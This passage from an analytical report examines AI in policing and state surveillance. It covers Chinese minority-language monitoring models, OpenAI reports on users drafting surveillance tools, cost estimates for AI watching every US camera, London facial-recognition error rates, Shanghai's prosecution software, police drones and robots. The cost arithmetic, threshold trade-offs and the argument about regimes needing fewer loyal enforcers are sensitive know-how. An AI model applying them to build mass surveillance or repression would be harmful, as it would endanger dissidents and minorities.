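The software is weakest in the languages of some of the people the Chinese government most wants to watch. Official statistics count 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans in China, and not all speak or read their group's language. That is a small market in a country of 1.4 billion, so companies have had little reason to spend money on it. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages poorly, but give no test scores. Some employers advertise for reviewers who can read Tibetan and Uyghur.

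The government is paying to close the gap. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to develop models in all four languages. The laboratory's stated aim is to build a platform for the "prevention and control" of public opinion. The platform would track topics, detect sentiment in text, pictures and video, and issue early warnings. Lhasa's city government announced a project for Tibetan models in June 2025, and three months later China Mobile's Tibetan branch was looking for a contractor to move a Tibetan model onto Huawei servers.

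Model performance may already differ by task. In 2025 DeepSeek launched a government service platform in the border city of Khorgos that is supposed to answer in Uyghur and Kazakh as well as Chinese and Russian. Telling a resident which form to fill in is much easier than noticing that a line of poetry refers to a detained relative, so a model could be good enough for the service platform but not for censorship.

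Israel and China both needed examples of how people actually speak and write, and neither could meet that need just by buying the best general model. A state that taps a minority's phones has many such examples, which gives it an advantage over any company that trains on the public internet.

### What OpenAI's users were building

OpenAI publishes reports on accounts it has banned, and several describe people in China who were apparently designing surveillance tools. Most used ChatGPT for the paperwork, while the tools ran on something else or existed only as proposals.

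OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group that wrote sales pitches for an "Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". The group said the tool read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed its findings to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. One user had ChatGPT correct the tool's code, which referred most often to Meta's llama3.1:8b, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a good desktop computer. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had used the tool. If it worked as advertised, a model far below the frontier of the time could sort protest announcements from other posts.

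OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reports that a user who was probably connected to a government body wanted help describing a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs. Xinjiang's police were already matching databases in this way in 2017, so the system didn't obviously need a language model. The language model only drafted the proposal. Another user asked for project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content.

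The most detailed account comes from an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to polish status reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes these reports, which concerned "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. They mentioned AI for monitoring, profiling and translation. According to the reports, teams in the user's province had experimented with the open-weight language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and the object detector YOLOv8. The province had 300 operators, according to the same reports, and there were similar teams elsewhere.

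OpenAI could not confirm the list of models or the staffing, but it found traces online of several operations that the user described. Besides reading, those 300 people ran fake accounts and filed false complaints to get critics removed from platforms. The reports also described plain-clothes officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. Automated reading helps such a unit choose its targets, but officers still have to put up the posters.

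By 2026, one request covered something close to a complete monitoring system. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) reports that users whose vocabulary suggested they were Chinese police asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would automatically gather "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out risk notifications. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data.

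All of this evidence comes from people who did police work on an American company's website. OpenAI calls its evidence a limited snapshot and says it reflects individual users rather than institutions adopting its models. A police unit that runs everything on its own servers would not appear in it. The reports can therefore show what some users wanted and which models they named, but not how widely Chinese police use such tools.

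### A hundred million cameras

Dwarkesh estimates what it would cost to have a model look at every security camera in the United States. He assumes 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of $0.10 per million input tokens. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so for each camera:

31,536,000 ÷ 10 = 3,153,600 frames

3,153,600 × 1,000 ≈ 3.15 billion tokens

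3,150 million tokens × $0.10 per million ≈ $315

For 100 million cameras, the cost is about $31.5 billion a year, which he rounds to $30 billion. This total is proportional to each of his assumptions.

| One frame every | Share of cameras | Price per million tokens | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | all | $0.10 | $31.5 billion |
| 1 second | all | $0.10 | $315 billion |
| 1 minute | all | $0.10 | $5.3 billion |
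| 10 seconds | 10% | $0.10 | $3.2 billion |
| 10 seconds | all | $0.50 | $158 billion |
| 10 seconds | all | $0.01 | $3.2 billion |
| 1 minute | 1% | $0.10 | $53 million |

The right frame rate depends on what the police are looking for. One frame a minute is enough to notice that a crowd is gathering, but even with a frame every ten seconds, somebody could walk 14 metres between frames, or snatch a bag and leave the picture. If older software, such as a motion detector, passed on only the tenth of frames in which something had changed, the cost of the full national system would fall to about $3.2 billion at the original price.

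The estimate covers only the model's reading of the images, not its written output, transmission or storage. Writing a 50-token note on every frame, at four times the input price per token, would add 20%, or $6.3 billion. At 100 kilobytes a frame, the cameras would produce about 86 petabytes (86 million gigabytes) a day. Keeping only the notes would reduce storage roughly 500-fold, but then nobody could check them against the images.

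Access to the cameras may be harder to get. Many of them belong to shops, landlords and householders, and some store their footage only on site. An American government would have to persuade, pay or compel a huge number of owners before its model had any footage to analyze. A government that owns the cameras, as in much of urban China, does not have to do this.

Somebody also has to respond to the system's alarms. The system would examine 864 billion frames a day. If it raised a false alarm on one frame in a million, it would produce 864,000 false alarms a day, and checking them at ten minutes each would occupy 18,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Many would be repeats, because a coat on a hook mistaken for an intruder will be mistaken for one again ten seconds later, and simple software could merge those. Even so, the number of false alarms people have to check would grow with the number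 of frames examined.

At $315 a camera, using the model to watch Urumqi's 160,000 cameras would cost about $50 million a year. The thousand people who watched them in 2016 would cost $5 to 10 million at the wages Chinese companies now offer content reviewers. People are therefore still much cheaper, but a tenfold fall in the model's price would bring its cost down to theirs. They also see much less, since a person with nearly 500 cameras who gives each one a second needs about eight minutes to check them all. The model would check every camera every ten seconds, and its performance wouldn't drop overnight as a bored person's would.

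Dwarkesh assumes that a ten-cent model can do the job but doesn't test this. In the same piece, he guesses that the best models of early 2027 might be capable of enabling mass surveillance, with open-weight models following by 2028 at the latest. If that is right, his estimate applies the price of today's cheap models to work that may need better ones. Noting that a street is empty is easy, but telling an embrace from a struggle in a dark, grainy frame is much harder, and a single picture may not contain the answer. Unit 8200's chatbot showed the same weakness when it offered pipes as weapons, in a system with specialists on hand to correct it.

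### If the price keeps falling

Dwarkesh expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold every year. At that rate, watching the whole country would cost about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two, and by 2030 it might cost less than remodelling the White House. He gives no source for the rate, though all of these projections depend on it.

| Yearly fall in price | Cost after one year | After two years | After four years |
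|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3.2 million |
| Threefold | $10.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $389 million |
| Twofold | $15.8 billion | $7.9 billion | $2.0 billion |

After four years, the bill at the slowest of these rates would be more than 600 times the bill at the fastest, but a large state could afford even $2 billion a year. The reading itself is therefore much more certain to become cheap than the tenfold figure is to hold, provided the task stays the same. A model that describes an empty car park well enough today will still be good enough in 2030, so the state can save the full amount by which the price falls. If people learn to hide from the cheap model, the state may have to spend the saving on a better one.

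The other costs won't fall nearly as fast. Suppose that connection, storage and upkeep come to $50 a year for each camera, or $5 billion nationally. If the price of running the model fell tenfold in a year, these costs would exceed the model's by the end of it. From then on, most of the budget would go to cables, disks and maintenance workers, including people to wipe dust off the lenses, a recurring task that Minxin Pei observed in China.

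## Identifying and charging suspects in London and Shanghai

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) use cameras to look for people who are already on a list, which is a narrower job than describing everything that happens on a street. In Shanghai, prosecutors use software that recommends whom to arrest and what sentence to seek. It is much harder to tell whether such a recommendation is right than whether two pictures show the same face.

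### From a photograph to a stop

Before officers switch on the cameras, they compile a watchlist of photographs, such as those of people wanted by the courts or sex offenders under court-imposed conditions. According to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*, each British force makes its own list for a location and typically discards it afterwards. Software converts each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face.

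The cameras stand on a van or a lamppost. The software finds each face in the video, makes a template of it and compares it with every template on the list, producing a similarity score each time. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the Met's software for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Two pictures of the same person typically scored between 0.7 and 0.8. The highest score for two different people, excluding identical twins, was 0.653.

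If a score is above the threshold, the system alerts nearby officers. An officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. If someone who isn't wanted walks past, the system deletes their biometric data at once.

### A year of alerts

The force's annual report of October 2025 covers the year from September 2024. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, gives its main figures: 203 deployments, more than three million faces, 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. The system raised false alerts on ten people. That gives:

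false alerts per face: 10 ÷ 3,000,000 ≈ 1 in 300,000

precision of alerts: 2,067 ÷ 2,077 ≈ 99.5%

An average deployment scanned about 15,000 faces and produced ten alerts and five arrests, with one false alert in every twenty deployments. The precision figure includes all other alerts as correct, although some people may have left before anyone could check their identity.

For the calendar year 2025, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives 12 false alerts among more than three million faces, while Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* puts the number of faces at 4.2 million. By these counts, the system wrongly flagged about one face in 250,000 to 350,000.

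More than half of the alerts led to no arrest. Big Brother Watch objects in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. This is compatible with the high precision, because the police also use the watchlist to supervise people. In July 2025 the cameras in Lewisham picked out a registered sex offender whom a court had forbidden to hide his browsing history. Officers found a private browsing app on his device, and he went to prison for 20 months. The software only had to recognise his face, and would have done so equally well if he had been on the list for organising a protest.

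After checking the alerts, officers left alone four of the ten people falsely flagged and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. They arrested none of them. Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, in central London after a similar error, when the system mistook him for his brother, who was on a watchlist. He and another claimant challenged the force's policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The law firm CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* reports that the judges upheld the policy in April. The government has since announced a law specific to the technology and a watchdog that could stop a force from using it.

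### The people the cameras miss

Figures from street deployments don't measure how many people on the list walked past without an alert. To measure this, Mansfield used 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with a group of police cadets. In July and August 2022 they mixed with the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff, and each walked past the cameras about ten times. Mansfield's team later replayed the video against a list of 178,000 custody photographs, with and without the volunteers' pictures added.

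At a threshold of 0.64, which the Met typically uses, the software recognised people on the list 79% of the times they passed the cameras. At 0.56 it recognised them 94% of the time, but raised many more false alerts. False alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list, because every extra photograph is another chance of a wrong match. Mansfield therefore scaled the results down to a more realistic list of 10,000.

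The Met had 2,067 correct alerts that year. At a recognition rate of 79%, people on the list would have walked past about 2,600 times. The table applies the test results to those 2,600 passes and to three million faces.

| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alert rate, list of 10,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | below 0.004% | 2,050 | below 120 | above 94% |
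| 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | 2,210 | 420 | 84% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.027% | 2,290 | 810 | 74% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | 2,440 | 1,950 | 56% |

By setting the match threshold at 0.64 instead of 0.56, the Met each year misses perhaps 400 more people on its watchlist but avoids well over a thousand false alerts. A government that cared more about missing suspects than about wrongful stops could use the same software and cameras and choose a threshold from the other end of the table.

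The recognition rates would probably be lower for real suspects. The volunteers were told to walk through the cameras' field of view and not to look down at their phones. The Met announces each deployment in advance and puts up signs, so a wanted person who reads them can take another street.

### Errors by group

At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised 91% of Asian, 89% of White and 86% of Black volunteers, differences small enough to be due to chance. It recognised 83% of Black women, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Age and crowding mattered more. The software recognised 84% of people under 21 and 93% of those over 42, partly because most of the youngest volunteers came on the busiest day, when taller people hid shorter ones from the camera.

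At the low threshold of 0.56, with the full list of 178,000, the software wrongly matched 33 volunteers. Of these, 22 were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. At 0.60 and above, there were too few errors to compare groups, and Mansfield recommends a threshold of at least 0.60 where possible.

In actual use, eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. In the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force calls this a very small sample and says the imbalance is not statistically significant. That depends partly on the share of passers-by who were Black. If it was 30% and everyone was equally likely to be misidentified, the chance of at least eight in ten would be about 0.2%. If it was half, the chance would be about 5%. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, because a face can only be confused with one on the list. Ten errors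 are few for a city of London's size, but they are enough to make equal treatment doubtful.

### Why a list is easier than a prediction

If the estimate of 2,600 passes is right, about one in 1,150 faces that passed the cameras belonged to someone on the list. That is nearly 90 times the base rate in Anastasopoulos and Lian's example of ten threats in a million people. The higher base rate only partly explains the high precision. Even if just ten in a million passers-by had been on the list, about 70% of the alerts would have been correct, because the software rarely mistakes one face for another.

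Facial recognition can be this accurate because the police already have a photograph of the person they are looking for. Predicting who will commit a crime next year is harder because the police have nothing equivalent to match, and the debts and phone calls recorded in databases are common among people who will never commit one.

Face matching is also easy to check. An officer can usually establish who somebody is within five minutes, and a laboratory can hire 401 people whose identities it knows and count the software's errors. Predictions of crime are harder to test because a laboratory can't know in advance who will offend. If police detain a man because a program predicts he will offend, and he then commits no crime, the prediction may have been wrong or the detention may have prevented the crime.

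Detectives and judges still have to decide who is wanted before the cameras arrive, and those are the most difficult judgements. Face recognition depends on them to put the right people on the watchlist and on the police to choose the right place to scan. Between February and July 2026 the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations. At the Met's rate, that would have produced about 350 alerts, but Biometric Update reports only one, which was false.

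### What London's police still do

The software compares every passing face with a long list of photographs. Hardly anybody did this before, because no officer can memorise thousands of faces, so the software hasn't eliminated a job. It may reduce the time detectives spend looking for wanted people at old addresses, but an officer still has to check each alert, stop the person and make the arrest.

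This need for officers limits how much the cameras can do. The Met tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), staff monitor such cameras remotely while officers on the ground identify the people matched. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 470,000 faces scanned and one false alert. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* gives 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes of deployment, which implies that the cameras were in use for only about 100 hours in six months. Cameras can run day and night, but an alert is of little use if no officer is there to act on it.

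The Met's published figures do not include the number of officers at a deployment. The British Transport Police trial took nearly 100 police hours for 18 deployments, or about five and a half hours each, but its officers had only one alert to deal with. If the Met used a team of ten in Croydon, the team spent almost six officer-hours on the street for every arrest, not counting paperwork. That is little time if the alternative is weeks of searching, but the work still requires officers.

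Police still make most arrests without face recognition, even where they use it heavily. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, the system raised 214 alerts and contributed to 121 of 636 arrests, or 19%, according to the news site Arab 48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026).

None of this requires a frontier model. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, police were already using the software that Mansfield tested. It was much better than its predecessor, which had recognised 72% of listed people and raised a false alert on one passer-by in a thousand. The Japanese company NEC makes it, but the Met could buy something similar elsewhere. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a rival product tested on the same videos recognised 89% of listed people, with one false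 alert per 5,700 faces when using a watchlist of 18,000.

### Pudong's City Brain

Pudong, a district of Shanghai, has combined its cameras and sensors in one operations centre since 2018. Ryan and colleagues describe this "City Brain" using Chinese procurement documents and state media. It tracks 150 "vital signs", including emergency calls, visitors to parks and illegally dumped rubbish. Western media reported in 2021 that it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. Neighbourhood and township platforms feed data to the district centre, which by 2019 shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police.

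The most ambitious plan for automating enforcement comes from Zhangjiang, one of those townships. In 2023 it commissioned Baidu to build a platform that would analyse 2,300 video feeds. The platform was to detect illegally parked cars, street vendors, badly parked hire bikes and shops that had spread onto the road, and to raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. According to the tender, it would "automatically discover and intelligently enforce the law" and replace patrols with a "contactless" method.

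Ryan and colleagues can't tell from Chinese sources how this works in practice. They suggest the system might identify a car's owner and issue the fine electronically, or drones might write the tickets. The tender shows what the town wanted to buy, which is weaker evidence than a count of fines issued without an officer.

Contactless fines are plausible for parked cars, as in the earlier example. A street vendor has no number plate, but face recognition might identify her. Arrests still need officers. In Hangzhou in 2020, software matched a man in the street to a known fugitive, and officers took 17 minutes to reach and arrest him.

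If the platform works as the tender describes, it would replace inspectors' routine patrols for minor violations. Staff would still remove people and objects, and presumably handle disputes over fines. Reading plates and detecting parked cars requires only the kind of computer vision that was widely sold before 2020. Ryan and colleagues found no announcement that Pudong's system used language models, though Baidu advertises such models on the cloud service that hosts parts of the system.

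### Shanghai's 206 System

The 206 System takes over after the police have a suspect. China's central commission for legal affairs assigned its development to Shanghai in 2017, and the city launched it in 2019. iFlyTek, a company that began with voice recognition, built it. The system joins the files of police, prosecutors and courts, and its reported functions run from routine checks to advice on a person's liberty:

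- It records how the police collected each piece of evidence and checks the evidence for gaps.
- It assesses whether a suspect meets the legal conditions for arrest.
- It rates how dangerous the suspect is to society, as a guide to whether to make an arrest or grant a suspended sentence.
- It can recommend a sentence.

A danger rating is a prediction about a person, so its mistakes are harder to find than mistakes in a mechanical task such as checking a file for a missing signature. Two academics with inside access, working with data from 2018 to 2021, found that decisions on arrest, bail and home surveillance drew on more than 50 variables. These included the severity of the alleged crime and whether the suspect had admitted it, but also occupation, assets and credit history. A suspect may therefore look more dangerous for being poor. Prosecutors told defendants only the final recommendation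 and gave them no full account of the data, the model or its accuracy, so defence lawyers had little basis for challenging it.

Court verdicts are a poor test of whether such a system is accurate. Chinese courts acquitted 418 people in 2024 and convicted 99.7% of defendants. A program that always recommended conviction would agree with the courts in 99.7% of cases without reading any case files. There is also no way to observe what a detained suspect would have done if released. A model trained on past cases can learn to imitate the decisions and prejudices of the prosecutors and judges involved and still appear to perform very well.

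Since 2023 Shanghai's prosecutors have also been developing a case-handling system based on language models. They trained its first models on more than 200,000 legal documents and added DeepSeek in March 2025. Ryan and colleagues think it probably works with the 206 System. Prosecutors who want to drop a case when the model recommends prosecution, or who prefer probation when it recommends prison, must explain why, fill in an approval form and send it to a superior.

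Both of these examples concern a prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the model. He can still be lenient, but doing so now takes extra work and draws his superior's attention, while agreeing with the model does neither. A busy prosecutor will be tempted to agree, and if he does so for that reason, he is delegating the decision to the model, even though the Supreme People's Court insists that AI only assists and never makes rulings.

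As in Xinjiang, the system therefore gives the government control over its officials, but the government still has to employ them. Superiors could always have looked for lenient prosecutors by reading their case files, but they don't have time to read thousands. The software compares every decision with its own recommendation and sends superiors only the ones that differ. This may catch a prosecutor who has taken a bribe to ask for probation, but it will just as readily catch one who thinks a defendant is innocent.

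### Review times in Anhui

Anhui, a province west of Shanghai, launched another iFlyTek system in April 2025. It handles cases of theft, intentional injury, traffic accidents and dangerous driving, and reportedly cuts the time prosecutors need to review each one by 50 to 70%. Ryan and colleagues repeat the figure but warn that officials want to look advanced and vendors want to sell, so both have a motive to exaggerate. They did not check such claims in detail and say some of the capabilities may be marketing or propaganda.

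The figure could be right, because these are common offences with similar files, and software can speed up summarising them. But it covers only review, which is one part of the job. If review takes half the time a prosecutor spends on a case, cutting that by 50 to 70% frees 25 to 35% of the total. Three prosecutors could then handle as many cases as four or five do now. Chinese courts have a backlog and too few trained lawyers, so the province may well use the time saved to process more cases rather than employ fewer people.

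Of these tasks, language models are best at reading and drafting, but earlier systems could already do both. From 2016 Jiangsu province used a "case management robot" that reviewed files, found similar cases, proposed sentences and generated opinions authorising arrests. Newer models can probably write better drafts, and Jiangsu invited bids for an upgrade in December 2024. The 206 System had been running for about four years when Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models.

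### DeepSeek in police stations

Many Chinese police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek, often to assess risks, dispatch officers and analyse data. The bureau in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said its platform could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles to help it deploy police.

Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a Jamestown Foundation article, conclude more modestly that police are testing DeepSeek for combining case data, writing incident reports and advising officers at the scene. Most of these applications are pilots. Local bureaus remain extraordinarily labour-intensive and mostly use DeepSeek to draft documents and for other basic tasks.

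Their evidence for this last point is thin. They cite Minxin Pei's *The Sentinel State* to put the announcements in perspective, but the book came out in 2024, before the announcements were made. It can support the claim that Chinese policing takes a lot of people, but it can't show how the police used a new model in 2025. The article's more enthusiastic claims, such as that DeepSeek is making video surveillance a way to anticipate trouble, rest largely on articles in Chinese police and security-industry journals that promote the technology. Neither side of the argument is backed by a count of hours saved or posts cut. OpenAI's 2026 report on "cyber special operations" is more recent, but it covers only one kind of police work and describes experiments with DeepSeek, not staff cuts.

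Drafting is nevertheless a real part of police work, and a bureau can automate it with a model well behind the frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, which dates from January 2025. An officer whose report takes ten minutes instead of an hour has more time for street work. But he still has to go to the scene and tell the model what he found before it can write the report.

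## Physical force: police drones, robots and crowds

Language models can write up arrests, but enforcement also involves physical work, such as making those arrests, patrolling, pursuing suspects, dispersing crowds, entering buildings, restraining people and guarding prisoners. A camera drone can do a large part of some of these tasks, but others require something like hands.

### Drones on emergency calls

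Many American police forces now send a drone to an emergency call while the patrol car is still on its way. Chula Vista, California, began doing this in 2018 and had flown more than 25,000 missions by 8 May 2026, according to DroneXL (2026). The drone maker Skydio reports more than 10,000 missions in Las Vegas in 2025. San Francisco's police make over 600 flights a month, according to *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026). The Los Angeles police sent out drones more than 3,500 times in a year, according to *Drones Take on Bigger Role as LAPD Looks Beyond Helicopters*, and made their drone unit permanent in August 2026.

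Two cities have published figures that give a better idea than flight counts of how much police work drones replaced. In Fresno, California, about 20% of the first 275 calls needed no officers on the ground, according to The Fresno Bee's *Calif. Police Department Expands Drone Program to Assist Officers* (2026). In Schenectady, New York, drones made 1,529 flights, according to the National League of Cities' *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026). They arrived before any patrol car on 868 flights, supported 84 arrests, and made a ground unit unnecessary on 497 calls, or roughly a third. The calls that needed no officers were presumably the easy ones, such as a fight that had ended before anyone arrived.

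Schenectady probably saved less labour than this suggests. Each drone needs a pilot, and the 1,529 flights averaged 14 minutes, which adds up to about 357 hours of pilots' time. If one officer would have spent half an hour on each of the 497 avoided trips, the drones saved about 250 hours. The city certainly gains speed, but it saves labour only if the average avoided trip would have taken more than 43 minutes of officers' time, for example two officers for 22 minutes each.

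Chula Vista's police drone programme employs a lieutenant, a sergeant and two full-time pilots, according to UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista’s Drone Program* (2026), which reprints a San Diego Union-Tribune report. Staff and maintenance cost $1.5 million a year, or about $480 per mission at the average pace of the past eight years. One of its drone models can take off, navigate and return on its own, so flying is no longer the hard part. But acting police chief Dan Peak says that "you still need a real police officer to show up" for emergency calls.

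Drones are also good at finding and following suspects, but an officer has to be close enough to make the arrest. On 148 of Fresno's 275 calls, the pilot had found a person or vehicle of interest before ground units arrived. A drone isn't held up by traffic lights, but it can't easily follow a man into a crowded shopping centre, and its battery soon runs down. The New Orleans police's *2025 Drone Annual Report* gives an average flight of 19 minutes and a maximum of 34.

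Patrol robots on the ground have had less success. In 2023 New York's police leased a wheeled robot, the Knightscope K5, for the Times Square subway station at about $9 an hour, and withdrew it within months. It couldn't climb stairs, and officers had to accompany it. Legged robots manage stairs better but run out of power sooner. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), puts the endurance of the best four-legged robots at two hours, so an eight-hour beat would take four charges. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground.

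### Gas, doors and handcuffs

Dispersing a crowd takes less dexterity than arresting someone in it, because the people only have to leave. In 2018 Israeli forces dropped tear gas from remotely piloted drones on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border fence. Drones keep police out of range of stones, but a small drone carries few canisters, the wind can blow the gas onto bystanders, and someone still has to clear any barricades and keep the crowd from returning.

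Police also use small drones inside buildings. In National City, next to Chula Vista, the tactical team may send one in to look for a gunman before officers enter. In Texas, the Bryan Police Department's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Team Annual Report* lists search warrants and support for tactical entries among the uses of its drones in 2025, and describes training more pilots. Sending a drone in first makes entry safer for officers, but they still have to go in. Drones can't fly through closed doors, and robots with arms are slow to open them. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from the company Physical Intelligence that took about five times as long as a person would to unlock a door with a key, and had apparently trained on that lock.

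None of these American programmes has a machine that can restrain a person. An officer making an arrest has to catch a moving arm, hold it firmly without breaking it, and react at once if the suspect bites, faints or reaches for something. Suppose an arrest has five steps (approach, grip, handcuff, search, walk to the car) and a robot succeeds at each 95% of the time. It would complete all five only 77% of the time, and each failure could injure someone.

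Walls and locks already confine prisoners, and cameras can monitor the corridors, but staff still search cells, break up fights, bring meals and take sick prisoners to hospital. A robot that replaced the staff would have to handle ordinary objects as well as people who resist.

### How well robots handle objects

The best-known figure on robots' dexterity comes from the AI Index, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks". eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the number to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark on which the best team completed 12.4% of tasks. The word "real" is misleading, because BEHAVIOR-1K runs in a simulator, without physical robots.

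The number is also out of date. In the 2026 edition of the BEHAVIOR contest, Stanford doubled the number of tasks to 100 and cut the time limit from twice the average human time to one and a half times. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that still completed 41.2% of the organisers' hidden test runs and came second. It uses a model with 16 billion parameters and nothing closed-source. But every team had 200 human demonstrations of each task to learn from, so the contest tests robots on tasks they have been trained on.

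There are also newer results from physical robots. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, tested a robot on 12 tabletop tasks, with 20 trials each. *WLA³* (2026) tested another robot on six tasks it had trained for, after changing the lighting, the background and the positions of objects. Rivière and Denain report that a DYNA Robotics robot folded napkins for 24 hours.

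| Test | Setting | Success |
|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR, best team of 2025 | 50 household tasks, simulated | 12.4% |
| BEHAVIOR 2026, He and colleagues | 100 household tasks, simulated | 41.2% |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* | 12 tabletop tasks, physical robot | 57.9% |
| *WLA³* | Six trained tasks in altered surroundings, physical robot | 81.9% |
| DYNA Robotics, in Rivière and Denain | Folding napkins, physical robot | 99.4% |

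The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but robots clearly do best when the job is narrow and the surroundings are predictable. Rivière and Denain explain that moving around is much easier than handling things because a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. Unfamiliar conditions lower scores further. In simulated tests in *X2Real* (2026), one robot model's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when conditions differed from those in training. An arrest usually takes place somewhere the robot has never been, and involves a person who is trying to get away.

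Frontier models help with some of this. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra steer the simulated robot on 14 tasks that their own trained model did badly. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.108 to 0.639. The team had picked those tasks because Astra did better on them, so the gap exaggerates its general advantage. Another team used Astra on all 100 tasks, trying each only once, and reported a success rate of 37%, slightly below what He and colleagues achieved with their much smaller model. According to He and colleagues, the Astra system needed more than 400 minutes per task, including preparation, which would be too slow for dealing with a suspect. The human demonstrations averaged under six minutes.

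Progress is fast, so these numbers should not reassure anyone for long. The best simulated result more than tripled in a year. In the Shanghai experiments, a coffee-making robot that fumbled a filter recovered in 14% of trials at one step and 8% at another. After the team trained a small add-on for such failures, those rates rose to 94% and 82%. Robots can evidently get much better at recovering from a specific failure once somebody has collected examples. Collecting examples of people resisting arrest would be harder, and every failed attempt to restrain someone could hurt somebody.

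### Operators in a guarded room

A ruler may be able to manage with fewer loyal forces before robots can work alone. In March 2016 the political scientist Heather Roff argued on the blog Duck of Minerva that dictators would want autonomous weapons to use against their own populations. A reader commented that less advanced technology could already reduce the number of loyal forces a regime needs.

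The reader assumed that riot-control robots would still need a lot of remote human supervision. There could be fewer operators than the police they replaced, and superiors could use digital records to check what each operator did. The operators would also be less willing to risk their lives in a fight, and they would work in a few central locations, where a handful of armed loyalists could manage many unarmed operators.

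If a government replaces 1,000 riot police with 1,000 machines, each with its own operator, it saves no labour. But if one armed guard can control 20 unarmed operators, the government needs the loyalty of 50 armed people instead of 1,000. If each operator can also run ten machines, it needs 100 operators and five guards. The argument therefore depends on moving the people who do police work away from the street and from their weapons, and it holds even if AI does none of that work.

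Refusal would also be less effective. A riot policeman who changes sides takes his weapon with him and leaves a gap in the line, but if a remote operator refuses, a supervisor can give his machine to the person at the next desk. A mass refusal would still work, but the operators would have to organise it in a building full of guards and recording equipment.

The reader added that robots could suppress protests without giving the opposition powerful symbols. Police who fear for their lives may shoot, while a government can risk losing a robot and so can rely more on nonlethal force. This is plausible, though film of a robot gassing an old woman would also be a powerful symbol.

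American police have already centralised their drone operators, for reasons unrelated to loyalty. Las Vegas pilots fly from one operations centre, and *Milwaukee Police Send Out the Drones* (Jannene, 2026) describes a pilot at a desk. The pilots mostly watch and report, so these programmes show that centralised operation is practical for surveillance, but not that a room of operators could clear a crowd from a square.

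### Batteries, radio links and magnets

A remote operator sees only what the robot's camera shows. As Anastasopoulos and Lian recount, protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and the same methods could partly blind a riot robot. If the radio link fails, a remotely controlled robot has to stop or continue on its own, whereas a policeman whose radio fails can still use his judgement. Jamming could therefore disable a whole fleet at once unless the robots could work without operators, which would again require more capable AI.

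Batteries limit the use of drones against a crowd that refuses to go home. If each flight lasts 25 minutes, keeping 100 drones in the air for ten hours takes 2,400 flights. Las Vegas averages about 1,700 a month. Docking stations can do only some of the charging and repairs, so technicians must do the rest. They could sabotage the fleet, but they never face the crowd, so they may find it easier to keep working than a policeman with a baton would.

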